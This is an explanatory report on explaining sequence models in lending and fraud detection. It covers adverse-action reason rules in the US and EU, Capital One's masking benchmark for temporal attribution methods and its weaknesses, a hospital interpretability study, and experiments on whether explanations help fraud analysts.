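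America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a low score alone is not a sufficient reason. A lender also may not tick the nearest reason on a standard form. For example, under Appendix C of the regulation (in the copy on CustomsMobile), a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A CFPB circular applied the same principle to AI models. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn in May 2025, but the withdrawal didn't change the regulation.

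European Union member states have had to apply the new consumer credit directive since November 20, 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) lets the consumer request human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and its logic.

Data protection law adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court said it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

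### From "the event four steps back" to a reason

Suppose the event that counts most against an applicant in a lender's model is described only as "the event four steps back". This would probably fail as an explanation in both jurisdictions, because it refers to a position in the lender's data that the applicant can't look up and that changes with every new event. The lender has to translate it into a description such as "returned payment of $300 on March 3".

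Even this may be inaccurate, because the model may have reacted to the amount, the payee or the long gap since the last salary, and American lenders must name the factor they actually scored. The lender must therefore find out which feature of the event mattered and check that changing it moves the score. If the returned payment counted only because it followed a new loan, the lender has to mention both. When there are dozens of small attributions and room for about four reasons, the lender also has to group events, such as "several returned payments since January", and measure each group's combined effect.

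The CFPB interpretation accepts two methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a baseline, which is the average of applicants who just passed in one method and the average of all applicants in the other. In a model that adds up a score for each factor, the results equal marginal Shapley values computed with the same reference group. The CFPB also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but a sequence model has no separate score for each factor, so it's unclear what the results should be similar to.

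A translated attribution seems to fit the American duty better, since that duty concerns the factors behind a refusal and doesn't require the lender to say how the applicant could get approved. In the EU, a lender could add a counterfactual such as "with no returned payments since January, we would have approved the loan". This can explain the refusal even though the applicant can't undo those payments, as long as the lender doesn't present it as advice.

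## Capital One's benchmark: checking attributions by masking past events

A lender that cites a returned payment as the reason for refusing a loan has to know that its model relied on that payment. The applicant's history can't show this, because it contains what the applicant did, not which events the model used. A later default can't show it either, since a model can be right for reasons nobody expected. On real data, researchers therefore usually use masking tests.

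### Masked histories the model has never seen

Masking an event creates an unrealistic input, so the prediction may change because of the gap rather than because the event mattered. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that plain masking tests sometimes rated random explanations above good ones.

One remedy, called remove and retrain, is to train a new model on data without the parts that the attribution method ranks highest. The new model learns from data with gaps, but the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. If an attribution method marks transfers only in fraud cases, the new model can learn that a missing transfer means fraud. Every attribution method also needs its own retrained model. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, add that the result describes the retrained model rather than the one that made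 the prediction.

Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing and use it to test every attribution method. To check this approach, they added increasing amounts of noise to integrated-gradients attributions for boiler sensor readings, so they knew the correct order of the versions, from least to most noisy. When they removed the parts of the input ranked most important, every test ordered the versions almost perfectly. When they removed the parts ranked least important, the correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for plain masking, 0.36 for remove and retrain, and 0.86 for their own test.

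### One model to explain, another to test

At the bank Capital One, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, use a similar idea on user histories. Their test has five steps:

1. Train model A on complete histories and compute an attribution for every event.
2. Train model B, the probe, which has the same design. During training, replace each event with zeros with a probability of 5%.
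3. Rank the events in each test history by attribution and divide them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the events.
4. Hide one group at a time from model B, leave the other 19 in place, and record the probability of the target outcome.
5. Average the attributions and the probabilities for each group over the test histories, and compute the correlation between the two.

If the attributions are right, hiding the group with the highest average attribution lowers the probability most, so the best score is −1. For example, if four groups have average attributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and hiding each one leaves a probability of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 respectively, the correlation between attribution and remaining probability is −1. If the probabilities were in the reverse order, it would be +1. A random ranking should score about 0.

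The benchmark uses video and film histories rather than payments. KuaiRand records which short videos people watched, and the task is to predict whether a user will watch the latest one for at least 18 seconds. Pandey and colleagues used 100 users and tested histories of 100 and 1,000 events. MovieLens contains film ratings from 6,040 users, and the task is to predict the next film from up to 200 earlier ones.

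Capital One's researchers ran the gradient and perturbation methods on a CNN and the attention methods on three transformers: a plain one and two designed for recommendations, SASRec and BERT4Rec. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, while DeepLIFT passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer. Attention tracing combines the attention weights of all layers, and Grad-SAM also multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

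| Method | Model | Videos, 100 events | Videos, 1,000 events | Films, 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | CNN | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradientSHAP | CNN | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| DeepLIFT | CNN | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| KernelSHAP | CNN | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| LIME | CNN | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| Grad-CAM | CNN | +0.067 | +0.458 | +0.021 |
| Attention tracing | Plain transformer | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
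| Attention tracing | SASRec | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| Attention tracing | BERT4Rec | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| Grad-SAM | Plain transformer | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| Grad-SAM | SASRec | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| Grad-SAM | BERT4Rec | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |

Integrated gradients stayed below −0.9 on all three datasets. Pandey and colleagues also recommend GradientSHAP, but it did worse than LIME on the film dataset. With their settings, an all-zero baseline and no added noise, GradientSHAP uses random points to estimate the same integral as integrated gradients. The gap between integrated gradients' −0.952 and GradientSHAP's −0.792 must come from sampling or some other numerical detail, which is a reason not to give small differences in the table much weight.

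Raw attention was unreliable. On the plain transformer with 100 videos, it scored +0.930, which means it ranked the events the wrong way round: hiding the events with the most attention lowered the probability least. On films, the same method scored −0.951 with the same type of model. An analyst couldn't tell from the weights alone whether the ranking was right or reversed.

Multiplying the weights by slopes mostly fixed this, except on the plain transformer with long histories. On that model, Grad-SAM scored −0.946 with 300 events but −0.368 with 500, −0.666 with 750 and −0.308 with 1,000. Pandey and colleagues suggest that attention spreads almost evenly over long histories, so the weights no longer distinguish between events. That can't be the full explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec use the same kind of attention and scored −0.983 and −0.923 with 1,000 events.

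The gradient results look much better than the 2020 failures on synthetic data, but this test scores only whole events, so it doesn't measure whether a method finds the feature that mattered. The CNN is also an easy model to explain. Each of its three layers combines an event with the two before it, so an event can interact with at most six earlier ones before the model averages over the whole history. To detect an account takeover, a model may have to connect a password change with a transfer 20 events later. Pandey and colleagues didn't run gradient methods on any transformer, so it remains unknown how well these methods would do on one trained on payments.

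### Noise, recency and popularity

Three further tests covered methods that had done well on the first test. In the noise test, Pandey and colleagues randomly replaced 5% to 25% of events with zeros and recomputed the attributions of the remaining events. Agreement with the original attributions fell by no more than 25% for any method, and integrated gradients was among the most stable.

To check for a recency effect, Capital One's researchers averaged the attributions at each position. With integrated gradients, the averages were flat on the video data but peaked at the most recent events on the film data. The peak makes sense if people choose their next film based on the last few. At Nubank, gradient methods gave higher attributions to the first and last transactions, regardless of their content. The two findings are compatible because Nubank's transformer computes its score from the final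 position, while Capital One's CNN averages over all positions.

To check for popularity bias, Pandey and colleagues compared how often each video or film appeared in the training data with its average attribution. The correlations ranged from −0.146 to +0.110, so the methods didn't simply mark common items. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the attributions reflect users' true preferences, because a model can respond to many things besides popularity and preference.

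### Weak points in the masking test

The most serious problem is that the benchmark tests attributions on model B, while the predictions that need explaining come from model A. If a history contains two password changes, model A may rely on the first and model B on the second. A correct attribution for A would then get a poor score. A method that marks generally informative events can also score well even if A ignores them. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that masking scores can differ dramatically between language models with the same design and similar accuracy. Wei and colleagues' objection to remove-and-retrain also applies here.

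The probe also solves the problem of unrealistic inputs only for model B, which has learned that zeros mean a missing event. Model A was never trained on all-zero events, but most of the methods compute its attributions from an all-zero baseline. Using zeros as both the baseline and the mask probably favours these methods over raw attention, which has no baseline.

A bank could avoid both problems by deploying model B and explaining that model instead. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with text, training on a mix of masked and complete inputs, and finds no loss of accuracy. Turbé and colleagues did something similar for time series by training on noisy data.

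Some of the masked histories are unusual even for model B, because the gaps in its training data are scattered at random, whereas the top-ranked events may all be recent. The chance that random masking hides all of the last five events in a history is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The film histories have groups of ten, and integrated gradients concentrated on the latest films, so masking the top group probably often produced a kind of history that was absent from B's training.

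Masking 5% of events at a time also misses the joint effect of redundant events that don't fit in one group. Two password changes with equal attributions will usually fall into the same group, so the test masks them together and measures their joint effect. But twelve salary deposits in a history of 100 events span at least three groups of five. Masking one group leaves at least seven deposits, so the prediction barely changes, and a method that correctly gave the deposits high attributions loses points.

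Another weakness is that the attributions lose their sign. Pandey and colleagues combine the many numbers for each event into one by taking the length of the vector, which is never negative. Events with opposite effects can then end up in the same group and cancel out, which the cumulative prediction difference was designed to avoid. The lost sign also allows a milder reading of the +0.930, because attention may have picked out events that mattered but counted against the target outcome.

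The averaging in the last step can also hide bad explanations. If the attributions for the four groups above are right for half of the users and random for the other half, hiding any group leaves an average probability of 0.575 for the users with random attributions. Over all users, the averages become 0.5375, 0.5625, 0.5875 and 0.6125, and the correlation is still exactly −1. With enough users, a method could get a nearly perfect score even if most of its explanations were worthless. The size of the effect doesn't change the score either, since probabilities of 0.697, 0.698, 0.699 and 0.700 would also give −1.

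Wei and colleagues show that this happens in practice. When they masked the 15% of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest in synthetic series, the model's score fell by 0.66 on average. For some series it hardly fell, and in those, DeepSHAP had marked points scattered across the series instead of the informative stretch. They recommend looking at the full distribution of score drops. A bank that has to justify individual alerts should do the same and report the share of customers for whom masking the top events changed the score more than masking random ones.

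The choice of comparison can also determine the result. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied detectors that look for employee misconduct in simulated activity logs. The explanations identify patterns inside the network rather than events. To test them, Angdembay removed the patterns and compared the effect with that of a control, which changed the network in a way as similar as possible to the removal but left the patterns in place. Similarity can be measured in two standard ways. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18% of the way from one measure to the other was enough to remove at least 58% of the measured effect or reverse it.

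In another of Angdembay's tests, removing the patterns worsened the detector's predictions at least as much on ordinary days as on days of misconduct, so the patterns weren't specific to misconduct. The results from the days of misconduct alone had seemed to confirm the explanation. A bank that masks events should likewise choose its control in advance, such as masking random events of the same type, and run the test on ordinary payments as well as alerts.

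### A hospital study that favours attention

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Capital One's findings. It concludes that attention, used properly, explains predictions efficiently and faithfully, and that KernelSHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible.

They trained three models on hospital records from MIMIC-IV: a recurrent network, the same network with an attention layer, and a transformer. Each model predicted death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes, which makes nine combinations of model and task. For about 1,000 patients per task, they measured how far the predicted probability fell after removing the features that a method ranked as relevant (comprehensiveness, which should be high) and after removing those it ranked as irrelevant (sufficiency, which should be low).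 They compared methods by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing the relevant features lowers the probability by 0.6 and removing the irrelevant ones lowers it by 0.1, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Chefer's method, which weights attention by gradients, performed best. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations that had attention, and each of the other methods in at least five. Integrated gradients came second overall. Both integrated gradients and KernelSHAP beat a random ranking in all nine combinations, while LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to it in three.

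Much of the contradiction comes from using "attention" to mean different methods. Fan and colleagues tested gradient-weighted attention, not the raw attention weights that failed in Capital One's benchmark. Gradient-weighted attention is close to Grad-SAM, which did well in most cases in that benchmark. Both studies also found integrated gradients reliable.

The results for DeepLIFT conflict, probably because of the type of model. It did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a model with attention, while Capital One ran it only on a CNN. Gradient-weighted attention may have done better in the hospital study because of sequence length. At Capital One it failed on only one of the three transformers, and only with 500 events or more, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a study with shorter histories.

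The two metrics also measure different things. Capital One's correlation measures whether the drops are proportional to the attributions, whatever their size, while the hospital score measures how large the drops are. A method that finds the few decisive events but ranks the rest badly can therefore do well on the hospital score and poorly on Capital One's correlation. Fan and colleagues also had no probe trained on masked data, so some of their drops may come from unrealistic inputs. Their transformer for predicting length of stay had learned little, with an accuracy of 24% compared with 59% for the recurrent network, and this was the only case where Chefer's method did badly.

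"Infeasible" refers to explaining every patient. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP (about 8 seconds each) and 64 hours with LIME (about 2 seconds each). That would be a problem for a bank that wanted to explain every customer's score every night, but not for one explaining a few hundred alerts a day. At that volume, LIME's poor record in both studies is a better reason to avoid it than its running time.

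### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

A faithful attribution helps an analyst only if it improves their decisions, and few researchers have checked whether it does. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) describe an early test at Feedzai. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases for which the model's score was inconclusive, half of which were fraudulent. With only the purchase data, the analysts were right 62% of the time. This fell to 51% when they also saw the model's score, and rose to between 57% and 60% when they saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter as well. The gain from adding an explanation was not statistically significant.

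*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa et al., 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. Fraud made up 15% of purchases, its actual share, and the analysts could refer a purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. Some explanations were fake and listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase's value, and a blocked legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

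| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 29.9% |

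The score made the analysts much faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 36% with LIME, although losses were highest with LIME.

With only three analysts, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The conditions also ran one after another, with SHAP first among the explanations and the fakes last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations. But practice should have made the analysts faster over time, so their slowdown once explanations were introduced is more convincing.

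These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask analysts for their opinion. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that finds accounts used to pass on stolen money. Its three analysts found SHAP charts slow to read and preferred summaries that a language model wrote from the SHAP values. The share of alerts that turned out to be correct rose from 61% to 89%, but this compares the new detection model with the old rules and doesn't measure the effect of the summaries. The language models tested also made mistakes, occasionally overstating a SHAP value tenfold.

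In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that followed a connected path higher than lists of features. This fits the idea that investigators think in sequences of events, though the study measured their impressions, not their decisions.

None of these analysts worked with a sequence model's attributions for past events. In both Feedzai studies, the explanations listed six features of a purchase, which an analyst could probably have found on the screen unaided. Highlighting one enrollment among 286 events might save more time. Amarasinghe's design would be a good way to test this. Analysts would review alerts in mixed order, some with only the score, some with the top-ranked past events highlighted, and some with random past events highlighted.
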